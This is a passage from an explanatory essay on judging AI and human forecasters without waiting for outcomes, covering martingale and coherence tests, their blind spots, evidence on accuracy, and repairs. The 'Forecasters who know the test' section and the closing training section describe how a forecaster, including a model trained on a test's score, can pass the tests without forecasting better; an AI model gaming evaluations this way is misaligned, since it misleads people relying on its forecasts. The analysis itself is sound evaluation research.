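The tests assume that the forecaster reports its honest expectation, but one whose job is to warn people may do better to exaggerate. Suppose that missing an event costs three times as much as a false alarm, so the penalty is 3(1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it doesn't. For an event with probability q, the forecast that minimises the expected penalty is

f = 3q / (1 + 2q).

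The ten-year event with a 5% hazard has a probability of 40.1%, but this forecaster reports 66.8%. After a quiet year it reports 63.8%. Weighted by their chances, its possible reports after one year average 65.6%, a predictable downward drift of 1.2 points. By the deadline its reports must average 40.1%, because they then match the outcomes. The forecaster handles the evidence perfectly, but it would fail a test for drift.

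The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. If underestimating is three times as bad per unit as overestimating, the best forecast is the value that the outcome has a 75% chance of falling below. When uncertainty follows a bell curve, that is about 0.67 standard deviations above the expected value. A forecaster whose standard deviation shrinks from 20 points to 5 as the date approaches will therefore lower its forecast by about 10 points on average. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* shows more generally that the best amount of bias changes over time with the uncertainty. *Properties of Optimal Forecasts*, by Timmermann and Patton, shows that all the standard properties of good forecasts can fail when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other and the process behind the data is nonlinear.

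If the tester knows how heavily the forecaster weighs each kind of error, the tester can undo the exaggeration. In the warning example, a report f implies a belief q = f / (3 − 2f), so a report of 25% means a belief of 10%, and the tests can use the recovered beliefs. When the weights are unknown, Patton and Timmermann propose estimating them from the forecasts and outcomes, then checking whether any single set of weights fits all the evidence. The check is needed because some choice of weights could explain almost any one bias. It requires outcomes, so it can't yet be used on forecasts about 2036. For an AI system, it is simpler to ask for a probability under a symmetric rule such as the Brier score, and to decide separately when to issue a warning.

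## Which errors do the tests miss?

Bad forecasters can pass these tests. The tests check how a forecaster's probabilities change and whether they are consistent with each other, so they can only catch errors that affect one or the other. A forecaster that makes the same mistake every time may pass them for years.

### Forecasters that learn nothing

The simplest case is a forecaster that always answers 50%. It never revises its forecasts, so its average revision, belief movement and uncertainty reduction are all zero. Its forecasts have zero variance at every horizon, which Patton and Timmermann's bounds allow. A tester can't calculate the lagged-revision regression or the Martingale Score, because both need a predictor that varies. The forecaster also passes seven of the ten coherence checks that Paleka and colleagues built.

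Even after the outcomes arrive, the movement test doesn't catch a forecaster who stays at 50% on every event until then, because going from 50% to either 0% or 100% adds 0.25 to movement and removes exactly 0.25 of uncertainty. The average revision is more useful. If only 20% of the events happen, the final revisions average −30 points.

Some of the tests can also miss a steady drift. Suppose a forecaster adds 3 points to all its forecasts every month, whatever the news. The Martingale Score is a slope, and a uniform rise changes only the intercept, so the score is zero. If the forecasts average 50%, the movement test also gives zero, because rises towards 50% cancel rises away from it. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift towards one outcome.

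### Information the forecaster never uses

The martingale property is always relative to some body of information. Akke and colleagues define it relative to what each language model has observed, so a model that has observed very little can still satisfy it. So can a forecaster that ignores most of what it could read. If J(t) is the part of the evidence it uses, and its forecast is p(t) = E[Y | J(t)], then the usual derivation gives E[p(t+1) | J(t)] = p(t), however little J(t) contains.

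Suppose an event starts at 50% and two independent sources report on it. One is right three times out of four and the other nine times out of ten, but the forecaster reads only the first. Its forecast moves to 75% or 25%, so its movement and uncertainty reduction are equal, as they should be, at 0.0625. Its expected Brier score is 0.19. A forecaster that read both sources would get 0.08.

A tester can detect part of the problem, but only by thinking to check whether the ignored source predicts revisions. Suppose the better source comes first and justifies a forecast of 90%, but the forecaster stays at 50%. When it later reads the weaker source, its forecast rises to 60% on average, so the better source predicts a revision of 10 points. The other 30 points of the error can't be detected until the outcome is known.

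### A coherent forecaster with the wrong hazard

A forecaster can use its evidence consistently and still have the wrong model. For example, if a forecaster believes an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, when the true figure is 2%, it will forecast a 40.1% chance that the event happens within ten years. The true chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%.

| Years without the event | Forecast | Correct forecast |
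|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.1% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 37.0% | 16.6% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 9.6% |
| 9 | 5.0% | 2.0% |

The forecaster calculates the middle column from its own 5% hazard estimate and the time remaining. While the question stays open, it would give the same figures whether the true hazard was 5% or 0.1%, so a tester cannot learn from them whether the forecaster is right. Its answers for different deadlines are also consistent with each other, as are its answers about its own future forecasts.

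The only thing that exposes the error is how many events happen early. In the first year, the forecast rises by 59.9 points if the event happens and falls by 3.15 points if it doesn't. With a true hazard of 2%, the average revision is

0.02 × 59.9 − 0.98 × 3.15 = −1.89 points.

The two possible revisions are 63.0 points apart, so their standard deviation is

63.0 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 8.82 points.

With n independent questions, the standard error of the average is 8.82 / √n. The expected t-statistic, which is the size of the average revision divided by its standard error, is therefore

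1.89 × √n / 8.82 = 0.214 × √n.

This reaches 2, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 87 questions.

Counting events gives the same answer. The two hazards differ by 0.03, and the standard deviation of a single yes-or-no outcome with a 2% chance is 0.14, so the ratio is again 0.214. All the questions start at 40.1%, so the movement test multiplies every revision by the same number and produces the same t-statistic. None of these tests is strictly outcome-free here, because they all depend on events that have already happened.

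The figure of 87 is also a little too low, because it relies on a bell-curve approximation that works poorly for rare events. Among 87 questions, the forecaster expects about four events in the first year, but on average fewer than two will happen. Even if the forecaster were right, there would be a 6.4% chance of seeing one event or none, so at the usual 5% threshold only a year with no events would count against the forecaster. That would happen just 17% of the time. With 155 questions, three events or fewer would count against the forecaster, and that would happen 62% of the time.

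Ten questions followed for nine years give about as much evidence as 87 followed for one, but after nine years the ten-year outcomes are almost due.

### When an error of level becomes visible

All of a forecaster's revisions, from today's forecast p(0) to the final 0% or 100%, add up to the outcome minus p(0). If the event's true probability is q, this sum is q − p(0) on average. An error in the level of a forecast must therefore show up in the average revisions eventually, but the timing varies. In the hazard example, the average total is −21.8 points, and less than a tenth of it appears in the first year.

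For other events, even less information arrives early on. Suppose several governments will vote on a treaty in 2035, and a forecaster gives it a 60% chance of passing when the right probability is 20%. If nothing informative happens before the vote, the forecaster has no reason to revise the forecast, and the tests can't detect any of the error in the nine years until then. Many long-range questions probably fall between these two cases.

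The forecaster might correct itself in the meantime, but only if it gives some weight to the possibility that it is wrong. According to a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins, described in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a forecaster's predictions eventually come to match what happens if its starting beliefs give the truth some weight. Otherwise, its predictions may never do so. A forecaster that is certain of the 5% hazard will keep using it no matter how many years pass without the event.

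Even a forecaster with some doubt may learn slowly. Suppose it gives a 99% chance that all events of one type have an annual hazard of 5%, and a 1% chance that they have an annual hazard of 2%. If 2% is right, a typical question followed for a year multiplies the odds on 2% by only about 1.012. The forecaster needs about 380 question-years before it considers the two hazards equally likely. A tester without this strong initial opinion would notice the problem much sooner.

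A forecaster can follow Bayes' rule exactly and still go wrong because its starting beliefs are wrong. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that, in this situation, the rule can frequently give high probabilities to some false hypotheses. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, show that some ways of breaking Bayes' rule outperform it when the forecaster's model is wrong. The tests could then favour a forecaster that follows the rule over a better one that breaks it.

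### Rare catastrophes

Suppose a type of disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, but a forecaster believes the chance is 0.1%. The forecaster will put the chance of a disaster in the next ten years at 1.0%, when the correct figure is 9.6%. There is a 90% chance that no disaster happens, in which case this forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a correct forecaster gets 0.009 (lower is better). Scoring the forecasts against the outcome would therefore usually favour the forecaster whose annual estimate was ten times too low.

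Two disasters would be strong evidence that a forecaster understates the risk. Over 170 independent question-years, its forecasts would imply only a 1.3% chance of two or more disasters, while the true rate would give about an even chance. A tester might find that many comparable questions about large earthquakes in different regions, but not about wars between great powers. Past cases may not help either. Paleka and colleagues point out that a tester checking pandemic forecasts in 2019 might have found no suitable past results to use.

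### Premises that all the questions share

Adding questions doesn't help the tests catch a mistaken assumption if all the questions depend on it. Suppose 400 questions about trade events depend on whether two countries keep an agreement. Each event has an 80% chance if the agreement survives and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The forecaster thinks the agreement has a 95% chance of surviving, when 60% is right, so it answers 77% to every question instead of 56%. Its conditional forecasts are correct, its answers are coherent, and it has no reason to revise them until there is news about the agreement.

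If the agreement collapses, all 400 forecasts drop from 77% to 20% at once, but the tester learns only that one event happened that the forecaster had given a 5% chance. If the agreement survives, which is more likely, the forecaster will look better than one that gave the right probability of collapse.

The problem is worse when the forecaster has never thought of the alternative. Coherence checks can't supply it, because they only compare answers the forecaster has already given. *Memo on the grain of truth problem* (2024), by a professional forecaster, argues that people whose hypotheses don't include the correct one may fail to identify dangers and can't process new information in the standard Bayesian way. It tentatively gives Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* as one example. The memo suggests that an AI race with China may not be inevitable, and that the United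 States might instead damage its own position while China stands by. It recommends putting less trust in any one framework and more effort into reacting quickly to surprises.

### Biases that cancel in an average

People tend to overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, so a test that averages over both can miss two large biases. The same can happen across subjects. Suppose a forecaster severely overreacts to evidence on political questions (the exponent of 2 described earlier) and severely underreacts to it on economic ones (the exponent of ½). On each question, its forecast starts at 20%, and it then sees one piece of evidence that is four times as likely under one outcome as under the other.

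| Questions | Share | Average movement | Average uncertainty reduction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 21% | 0.138 | 0.098 | 1.40 |
| Economics | 79% | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.51 |
| All | 100% | 0.038 | 0.038 | 1.00 |

The forecaster doesn't handle any question well but still passes the test overall. A tester can catch this by running the test separately on each group of questions. The tester can also split the data by time remaining, as Augenblick and colleagues did with sporting events. The groups should be chosen in advance, because with enough groups some will fail by chance.

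Errors in level can also cancel out. Suppose a forecaster assumes a 5% annual hazard for every event, when the true hazard is 2% for half of them and 8% for the other half. The number of events in the first year will match its forecast, so its revisions will average zero, even though its ten-year forecast should be 18% for the first half and 57% for the second.

### Almost any path fits some set of beliefs

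Whether a revision is rational depends on what news the forecaster expected, which a tester usually can't see. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) works out how much a forecaster could excuse by appealing to these unseen expectations. In the model, many identical people start with the same probabilities, receive independent news about the same question, and then report new probabilities. An analyst sees all the reports exactly but doesn't know what news the people thought they might receive, and has to decide whether they could have used Bayes' rule with some set of expectations, however mistaken.

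When a question has a finite number of possible answers, Bayes' rule requires only that later forecasts give no probability to any answer that people had ruled out at the start. If they began with a yes-or-no forecast above 0% and below 100%, any pattern of revisions is consistent with the rule.

In Molavi's example, everyone starts at 50%. A quarter of the people then go to 80%, and the rest go to 100%. Everybody's forecast rises, which looks like an obvious violation of the martingale property. But they might have begun with these beliefs:

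| Possible news | Chance of this news and the event | Chance of this news and no event | Forecast after this news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 25% | 6.25% | 80% |
| Conclusive | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| Bad | 0% | 43.75% | 0% |

The first column of chances adds up to 50%, the starting forecast, and each later forecast follows from Bayes' rule. These people thought there was a 43.75% chance of bad news, and it never came. They were wrong about the news but revised correctly. The forecaster with the 5% hazard is a milder case. Its forecast falls every year the event doesn't happen, because it gave the event some chance of happening that year.

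Most of Molavi's assumptions make it easier to reject Bayes' rule. Real forecasters differ from one another and state noisy probabilities, so more of their forecasts can be reconciled with the rule. An analyst with only one path has even less information. This is consistent with Augenblick and Rabin's cutoff for a single path, because the forecaster should have considered movement beyond the cutoff unlikely, but not impossible.

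For forecasts of quantities, such as inflation, a tester may not even have that cutoff. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values can be highly likely for a rational forecaster if nothing limits the possible outcomes. A forecast that keeps moving between 0.01 and 0.99 would be strange if the outcome had to be 0 or 1, but unremarkable if the outcome could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. A tester therefore needs the forecaster's stated uncertainty as well as its central forecast.

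The freedom shrinks when the tester limits which expectations count as reasonable. *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty* (Shmaya and Yariv, 2016) also finds that "anything goes" if participants may have any beliefs about how the experiment works. It then considers participants who know which kinds of news are possible but may be wrong about how often each occurs. As Molavi explains, the starting forecast must then lie between the lowest and highest later forecasts, which rules out the example above. If participants also know how often each kind of news occurs, the average later forecast must equal the starting one, which is called the martingale property.

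The martingale tests therefore jointly check whether the forecaster revises correctly and whether it has accurate expectations about the news. He et al. cite Molavi for the claim that the martingale property is the defining characteristic of Bayesian rationality, but Molavi now says this is true only for forecasters with correct beliefs about the news. In a later version of the paper, *Misspecified Bayesianism* (2025), Molavi doubts that Bayesian updating can be tested in many settings.

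Either fault matters to someone who relies on the forecasts. To separate them, a tester can ask the forecaster in advance for the probability that it will later give each possible forecast. In Molavi's example, people would have to state a 43.75% chance that their forecast will fall to 0%. If no forecast then fell to 0% on ten independent questions, that result would have had only a 0.3% chance under their own beliefs.

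### Forecasters who know the test

A forecaster that knows how the tester will judge it can pass deliberately, and the revision tests are particularly easy to pass. A forecaster could start every question at 50% and toss a coin each month to move up or down 5 points, stopping at 0% or 100%. Nobody can predict its revisions, and on average its movement equals its uncertainty reduction. It would pass every revision test until the outcomes arrived, and by then it might be certain of answers it had picked at random.

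Economists have studied a harder version of the problem, in which the tester does see outcomes. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with a simple test that compares a forecaster's average forecast with the share of events that happen. An ignorant forecaster can begin with 50%, then answer 100% whenever its forecasts so far add up to less than the number of events that have happened, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The sum is then always exactly half an event away from the true count, so after 100 events the average forecast is off by only half a percentage point. Most of the individual forecasts may be terrible, but the test misses this because it compares only averages.

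A more demanding test wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni consider all tests that an expert who knows the true probabilities will probably pass and that use only the outcomes and forecasts so far. They call this second property future-independence. They prove that an ignorant forecaster can pass any such test almost as reliably as an expert, whatever the outcomes turn out to be. If experts always have at least a 95% chance of passing, the ignorant forecaster can get as close to 95% as it likes. To do this, it has to know the test and choose its strategy at random at the start. Shmaya proved a similar result in 2008 for a very broad class of tests.

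*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) shows by example why randomness helps a forecaster pass. The tester has benchmark probabilities and passes a forecaster who gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. Ten yes-or-no outcomes have 1,024 possible sequences. The forecaster picks one at random, gives it zero probability, and spreads its benchmark probability over the others. This forecast beats the benchmark on every sequence except the one picked, so the forecaster has at least a 99.9% chance of passing.

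A tester can make it harder for an ignorant forecaster to pass by requiring forecasters to state at the start what they would predict after every possible sequence of events. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that experts are likely to pass and ignorant forecasters can't be sure of passing. But exposing an ignorant forecaster may take a very long time. *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) shows that an ignorant forecaster can put off rejection for any number of periods fixed in advance.

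The other way is to assume that events can follow only certain patterns. These results allow any pattern, even one that changes completely from one day to the next. Pomatto shows that if the tester can rule out enough patterns, it can catch ignorant forecasters in a finite time by comparing them with a forecaster that starts open-minded and learns from the data. The hazard calculation makes a strong assumption of this kind, that the 87 events are independent and have the same constant hazard. Under that assumption, the tester can tell that a forecaster who expects 5% a year is probably wrong.

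The theorems apply only partly to AI forecasts about 2036. They concern a forecaster that adjusts its strategy as outcomes arrive, while a system answering ten-year questions gets few outcomes to adjust to. They also prove that a successful strategy exists without showing that it is easy to calculate. And they assume a strategy designed to pass a known test. A language model answering a user's question needn't be following such a strategy, although training it on the test's score could have a similar effect. But the outcome-free tests are much easier to pass than the tests in these theorems, as the forecaster that always answers 50% shows.

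## Do forecasters that pass turn out to be more accurate?

Passing these tests doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster that always answers 50% can pass most of them. Among the systems people actually use, those that pass might still be more accurate, because a system with a better model of the world should both contradict itself less and forecast better. Several research groups have looked for this link, nearly always using questions that resolved within months.

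### Contradictions and Brier scores

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and treated each combination as a separate forecaster. They used 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 written from news articles, all resolved between May and August 2024. For each consistency check, they calculated the correlation across forecasters between the average size of the contradictions and the average Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a correlation near 1 means that the forecasters with the smallest contradictions were also the most accurate. The table shows the correlations for both of their measures of contradiction size, the profit that a contradiction guarantees and the frequentist measure.

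| Check | Profit, platform questions | Profit, news questions | Frequentist, platform questions | Frequentist, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chained conditional | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
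| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Disjunction | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Consistency on the conditional check correlated most strongly with accuracy, at up to 0.92 and still about 0.7 on the news questions. The negation check was much less reliable. On the news questions its correlation was −0.36 by the profit measure, so the forecasters with larger contradictions tended to be more accurate.

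Paleka and colleagues describe the best predictors as Bayesian checks, but expected evidence is also Bayesian, and it predicted accuracy poorly in three of the four columns. Hedging may explain the results better. A forecaster that always answers 50% fails the first three checks in the table and passes the other seven. The correlations average 0.70 for the first three and 0.28 for the other seven. A model that stays near 50% can do well on those seven checks and still have a Brier score close to 0.25, which weakens their link to accuracy. Conjunction is an exception, but testers who want to predict accuracy should probably give most weight to checks that a forecaster can't pass by staying near 50%.

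### Is general ability the explanation?

Contradictions might predict accuracy only because more capable models both contradict themselves less and forecast better. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam often used to compare language models. The correlations were 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined checks correlated more strongly with the Brier scores on both sets, but by the profit measure the correlations were only 0.07 and 0.11 higher.

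The more useful figure would be the correlation among forecasters of equal ability. If C stands for contradictions, E for exam errors and B for the Brier score, the partial correlation is

(r(C,B) − r(C,E) × r(E,B)) / √[(1 − r(C,E)²)(1 − r(E,B)²)].

If contradictions and exam errors had a correlation of 0.8, holding exam errors fixed would reduce the platform result from 0.62 to 0.36 by the profit measure, but only from 0.85 to 0.82 by the frequentist one. Some differences in ability would remain, because an exam measures forecasting skill only roughly and some of the exam scores came from the closest available match to the forecaster.

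The sample was also small. Eight models, with and without reasoning, make at most 16 forecasters. The researchers dropped any with a Brier score worse than 0.25, because including them would have made the link look stronger. If 12 remained, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.62 would run from 0.07 to 0.88, and for −0.36 it would run from −0.77 to 0.27. These intervals are too narrow, because the calculation counts three sizes of Llama 3.1 as unrelated models. The highest correlation is probably an overestimate, because it was picked from 40.

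Another way to hold ability fixed is to alter one forecaster's answers. Yuan and colleagues did this in six ways with their GPT-5.1 system.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in negation and partition violations |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to reconcile the answers | −9.3% | −86% |
| Averaging ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Mechanical adjustment to coherence | −2.8% | −100% |
| Shrinking forecasts towards a common value | −0.9% | −3% |
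| Standard recalibration (Platt scaling) | +1.7% | +28% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The correlation between the two columns is only 0.22. Six methods are too few for a reliable estimate, but the two that removed every contradiction ranked third and last in accuracy. The trained model probably did best because it could check the reasoning behind each answer for mistakes. Without that reasoning, its improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%.

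### The Martingale Score and accuracy

He and colleagues regressed the Brier score on the absolute value of the Martingale Score across experimental setups, with various controls for domain, way of reasoning, model and prompt. Each setup combined one model, one prompt and one way of reasoning on more than 100 questions. Larger Martingale Scores went with worse accuracy. In forecasting with step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to a Brier score worse than 0.25. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, so many of these forecasters did no better than that, and the link between the two scores may not hold among good forecasters.

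He et al. conclude that entrenchment harms accuracy and say they demonstrated causality. Their experiment does show that telling models to argue only for their existing belief did harm. The Martingale Score rose in forecasting, and reasoning no longer brought beliefs closer to the truth. But the prompt also banned any mention of the opposing view, which could reduce accuracy whether or not it made revisions predictable. The regressions don't establish causality either. Controlling for model, prompt and way of reasoning removes the average effect of everything the researchers varied on purpose, so the remaining differences between setups could have many causes.

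Noise could also produce part of the link. Random errors in the judge's readings push the Martingale Score below zero and worsen the Brier score, so noisier setups can look more entrenched and less accurate when the sign is ignored. In forecasting, the Martingale Scores for debate were mostly negative. Researchers could recheck the result with the noise correction from Akke and colleagues, which would work on most chains of reasoning.

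How much harm entrenchment does depends on where the forecaster starts. Suppose its first beliefs have a variance of V across questions, and reasoning multiplies each belief's distance from the average by 1 + m. Let c be the slope from regressing outcomes on the first beliefs, which is 1 if those beliefs were neither too extreme nor too cautious. If the average belief is correct, the Brier score rises by

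V × [m² + 2m(1 − c)].

Six steps with a Martingale Score of 0.04 give an m of about 0.27. Suppose the first beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.25. If they were as far from the average as they should have been (c = 1), this entrenchment worsens the Brier score by only 0.004. If they were twice that far (c = 0.5), it worsens the score by 0.021. If they were too cautious, the same entrenchment could improve accuracy. The Martingale Score doesn't measure c, so it can't distinguish these cases.

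The evidence also comes from a single domain. He and colleagues write in their limitations that they didn't demonstrate the link for paper review, and they suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as ground truth. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they describe a drop in accuracy for paper review too.

In Akke and colleagues' experiments, failing the tests didn't distinguish good performance from bad. All five models overreacted on every dataset used for the belief tests, but they beat the best statistical method on two of those datasets and did worse than it on others. The models were choosing experiments rather than forecasting, but any test that every forecaster fails by a similar margin would have the same problem.

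### Flawed reasoning and correct answers

There is also evidence against a link. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* examined 150 attempts by leading AI agents to answer 30 live Polymarket questions. The researchers looked for errors in the reasoning, such as overstating evidence or changing a probability without enough support, and verified them by hand. Attempts with errors predicted the correct outcome about as often as attempts without them. The researchers took this as a reason not to judge reasoning by outcomes, but it is equally a reason to doubt that checking reasoning will identify the accurate forecasts.

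This comparison could easily have missed a modest link. If half of the attempts had contained errors and about 70% had predicted the outcome correctly, a gap of less than 15 percentage points would not have been statistically significant, even if all 150 attempts had been independent, and they covered only 30 outcomes. Counting correct predictions also ignores how confident the agent was. An agent that moves from 70% to 95% for no good reason still predicts the same outcome, but its expected Brier score gets worse. The same paper reports that training an agent on a reasoning rubric that ignored outcomes improved its Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.192 to 0.151.

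Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasoner*, found only a weak link between reasoning quality and accuracy, even when they graded reasoning with hindsight. After each question resolved, they used AI agents to compile the events that had led to the outcome, then checked how many of the most important ones each forecaster had identified. Agents that drew causal diagrams without searching identified 5.1% of these events when their forecasts were correct and 4.7% when they were incorrect. For agents that only searched, the hindsight evidence included 63.7% of the sources behind correct forecasts and 61.5% of those behind incorrect ones. The gap was large only when agents did both, at 62.6% against 48.0%. A grader working before the outcome would not know which events and sources would matter, so it would probably find single forecasts even harder to judge.

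The link between good reasoning and accuracy is much clearer when researchers average over many forecasts by the same person, because even a well-founded forecast of 10% will look wrong one time in ten. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied 55,463 forecasts that people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015, each with a written explanation. GPT-4o graded the explanations for sixty features, such as the use of past frequencies or extreme confidence. The combined grade had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The researchers used outcomes to decide how much weight each feature should get, but the same weights gave correlations of 0.16 and 0.46 on a separate set of forecasts.

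These grades were better at identifying weak forecasters than at picking out the best. When Karvetski and colleagues ranked forecasters by grade, accuracy rose by 0.24 standardised points within the bottom third, but by only 0.08 within the top third. A forecaster's accuracy in the previous year also predicted accuracy better than the grade did. The study concerns people's explanations rather than their revisions or contradictions. Still, testing AI systems without waiting for outcomes may also help rule out poor forecasters before anyone has a record of their accuracy.

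There is less evidence on how people's revisions relate to their accuracy. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites earlier work by Karvetski for the claim that expert forecasters revise more often than ordinary ones, but in smaller steps. Smaller steps would make excess movement less likely, because four rises of 5 points add 0.01 to belief movement, while one rise of 20 points adds 0.04. But several small steps in the same direction can also be a sign of slow revision, so the experts wouldn't necessarily pass.

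### Does the link last for years?

Paleka and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to longer horizons, but there is some reason to doubt this. Over a few weeks, many errors probably come from careless use of current evidence, which can also cause contradictions. Over ten years, more errors probably come from wrong hazard rates and mistaken assumptions, and a forecaster can make these errors while being perfectly consistent.

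For passing to predict accuracy at ten years, some forecasters must also be better than others at that range, and the historical record is a poor guide to whether they are. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from past forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score, few included probabilities, and there was usually no simple method to compare them with.

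In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored probabilities that experts had given in 1988 and 1997 for events within 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Long-range forecasting skill therefore seems to exist on some subjects, so a score that doesn't use outcomes could in principle detect it.

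AI forecasts have a much shorter record. ForecastBench's first round was in July 2024, and on its questions from public data series, only forecasts looking up to one year ahead have come due. The next ones look three years ahead and come due in July 2027. Chi and colleagues' questions were open for a median of 86 days. In the main experiments, the agents forecast from the midpoint of that window, so about half of the forecasts looked ahead six weeks or less.

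### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could start with archived forecasts that many systems made on the same questions at several horizons. Most archives lack the logically related questions needed for consistency checks, but if a model's weights are public, researchers can ask it those questions now. Because the weights have not changed, its answers should be a fair guide to how consistent it was when it made the original forecasts, provided that it gets the same instructions and only the articles available at the time. For other systems, researchers have to ask the related questions when they collect the original forecasts.

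The researchers should choose one main score and publish their analysis plan before looking at any outcomes, because among 40 correlations, some will look strong by chance. They should also measure contradictions on one set of questions and accuracy on another. Otherwise, one careless answer could worsen both scores and create a correlation that doesn't hold for other questions.

They could then fit a separate regression at each horizon h:

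Brier score at h = a(h) + b(h) × contradictions + c(h) × short-range Brier score + an unpredictable remainder.

The short-range Brier score is a proxy for general ability. It is also the main alternative to the outcome-free score, since a tester can obtain it within a few months. If b(h) is positive at one, three and five years, contradictions provide information about long-range accuracy that a short-range record doesn't. If b(h) falls to zero as the horizon grows, the tests are useful only for judging short-range forecasting. As a further control, the researchers could run each model with several prompts and search tools, and compare only versions of the same model.

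The study would need about 85 independent forecasters to have an 80% chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.3. ForecastBench has hundreds of entries, but many are variants of the same model. The study would also need many questions. Suppose forecasters' true Brier scores have a standard deviation of 0.02, and chance adds a standard deviation of 0.15 on each question. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as about 0.41 with 50 independent questions and 0.58 with 1,000. The questions should come from several starting years, so that a single war or recession doesn't decide the result.

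The one-year comparison is possible now, but the ten-year one has to wait until at least 2034. In the meantime, researchers could try the method on the human forecasts from 1988 and 1997. An expert's probabilities for 5, 10 and 25 years imply a set of hazards, which researchers can check for contradictions and implausible jumps without using the outcomes. The last of these forecasts, the 25-year ones from 1997, came due in 2022, so researchers can already test whether the experts with more sensible hazards were more accurate.

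## Can the tests be used to train a forecaster?

An outcome-free test gives its result the same day, so a developer could use it to improve a forecaster as well as to judge one. The developer could correct a system's contradictory answers, or reward a model during training for answers that pass. If this worked, a model could learn to make better forecasts about 2036 long before the outcomes are known. But a model can also learn to pass the tests without becoming a better forecaster.

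### Repairing contradictory forecasts

In Paleka and colleagues' measure of contradiction, the prices that earn the trader the largest guaranteed profit are coherent, so they can replace the original forecasts. The researchers' system, ArbitrageForecaster, automates this replacement. Given a question, it writes logically related ones, asks an ordinary language model each question separately, calculates the coherent forecasts closest to the answers, and returns the forecast for the original question.

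For example, suppose the model gives an event 80% and its opposite 50%. The second answer implies 50% for the event, and the repaired forecast is 66.7%. Together, the two repaired forecasts are sure to beat the originals on the log score, which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities given to what happened. The smallest possible improvement equals the trader's guaranteed profit. But all of the improvement may be in one of the two answers. The system returns only the answer to the original question, and if 80% was right, the repair has made that answer worse.

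A single repair doesn't make the system coherent either. If the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase of it and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase, the repaired system gives about 55% to the question and 65% to the first paraphrase. Repairing the repaired answers narrows the gap, but the cost grows quickly. With all ten checks, one repair takes 49 calls to a language model, and four layers of repairs would cost about $2,500 per question.

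Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only a few checks, using GPT-4o-mini and questions written from news articles. The table shows each version's Brier score and its failure rate on four of the checks.

| Repaired four times for | Negation | Paraphrase | Conjunction | Conditional | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 43% | 27% | 20% | 88% | 0.185 |
| Negation | 9% | 17% | 65% | 96% | 0.201 |
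| Paraphrase | 44% | 3% | 12% | 95% | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 6% | 2% | 39% | 98% | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 53% | 18% | 5% | 87% | 0.173 |

The repairs improved results on the checks they targeted, but their effects on other checks and on accuracy were unpredictable. Repairing for negation more than tripled the failures on conjunction and made the forecasts less accurate. The repairs for paraphrase and expected evidence improved the Brier score by 5% and 6%. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or results on the other checks.

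Negation repairs may have done harm because models are worse at forecasting the opposite of a question than the question itself. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, their GPT-5.1 system had a Brier score of 0.152 on the original questions and a worse score, 0.176, on their opposites. A coherent forecaster would score the same on both. Because the answers to the opposite questions are less accurate, blending them in can make a good forecast worse. A paraphrase repair is more like averaging two answers to the same question, which removes some random error.

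### Training a model to reconcile its answers

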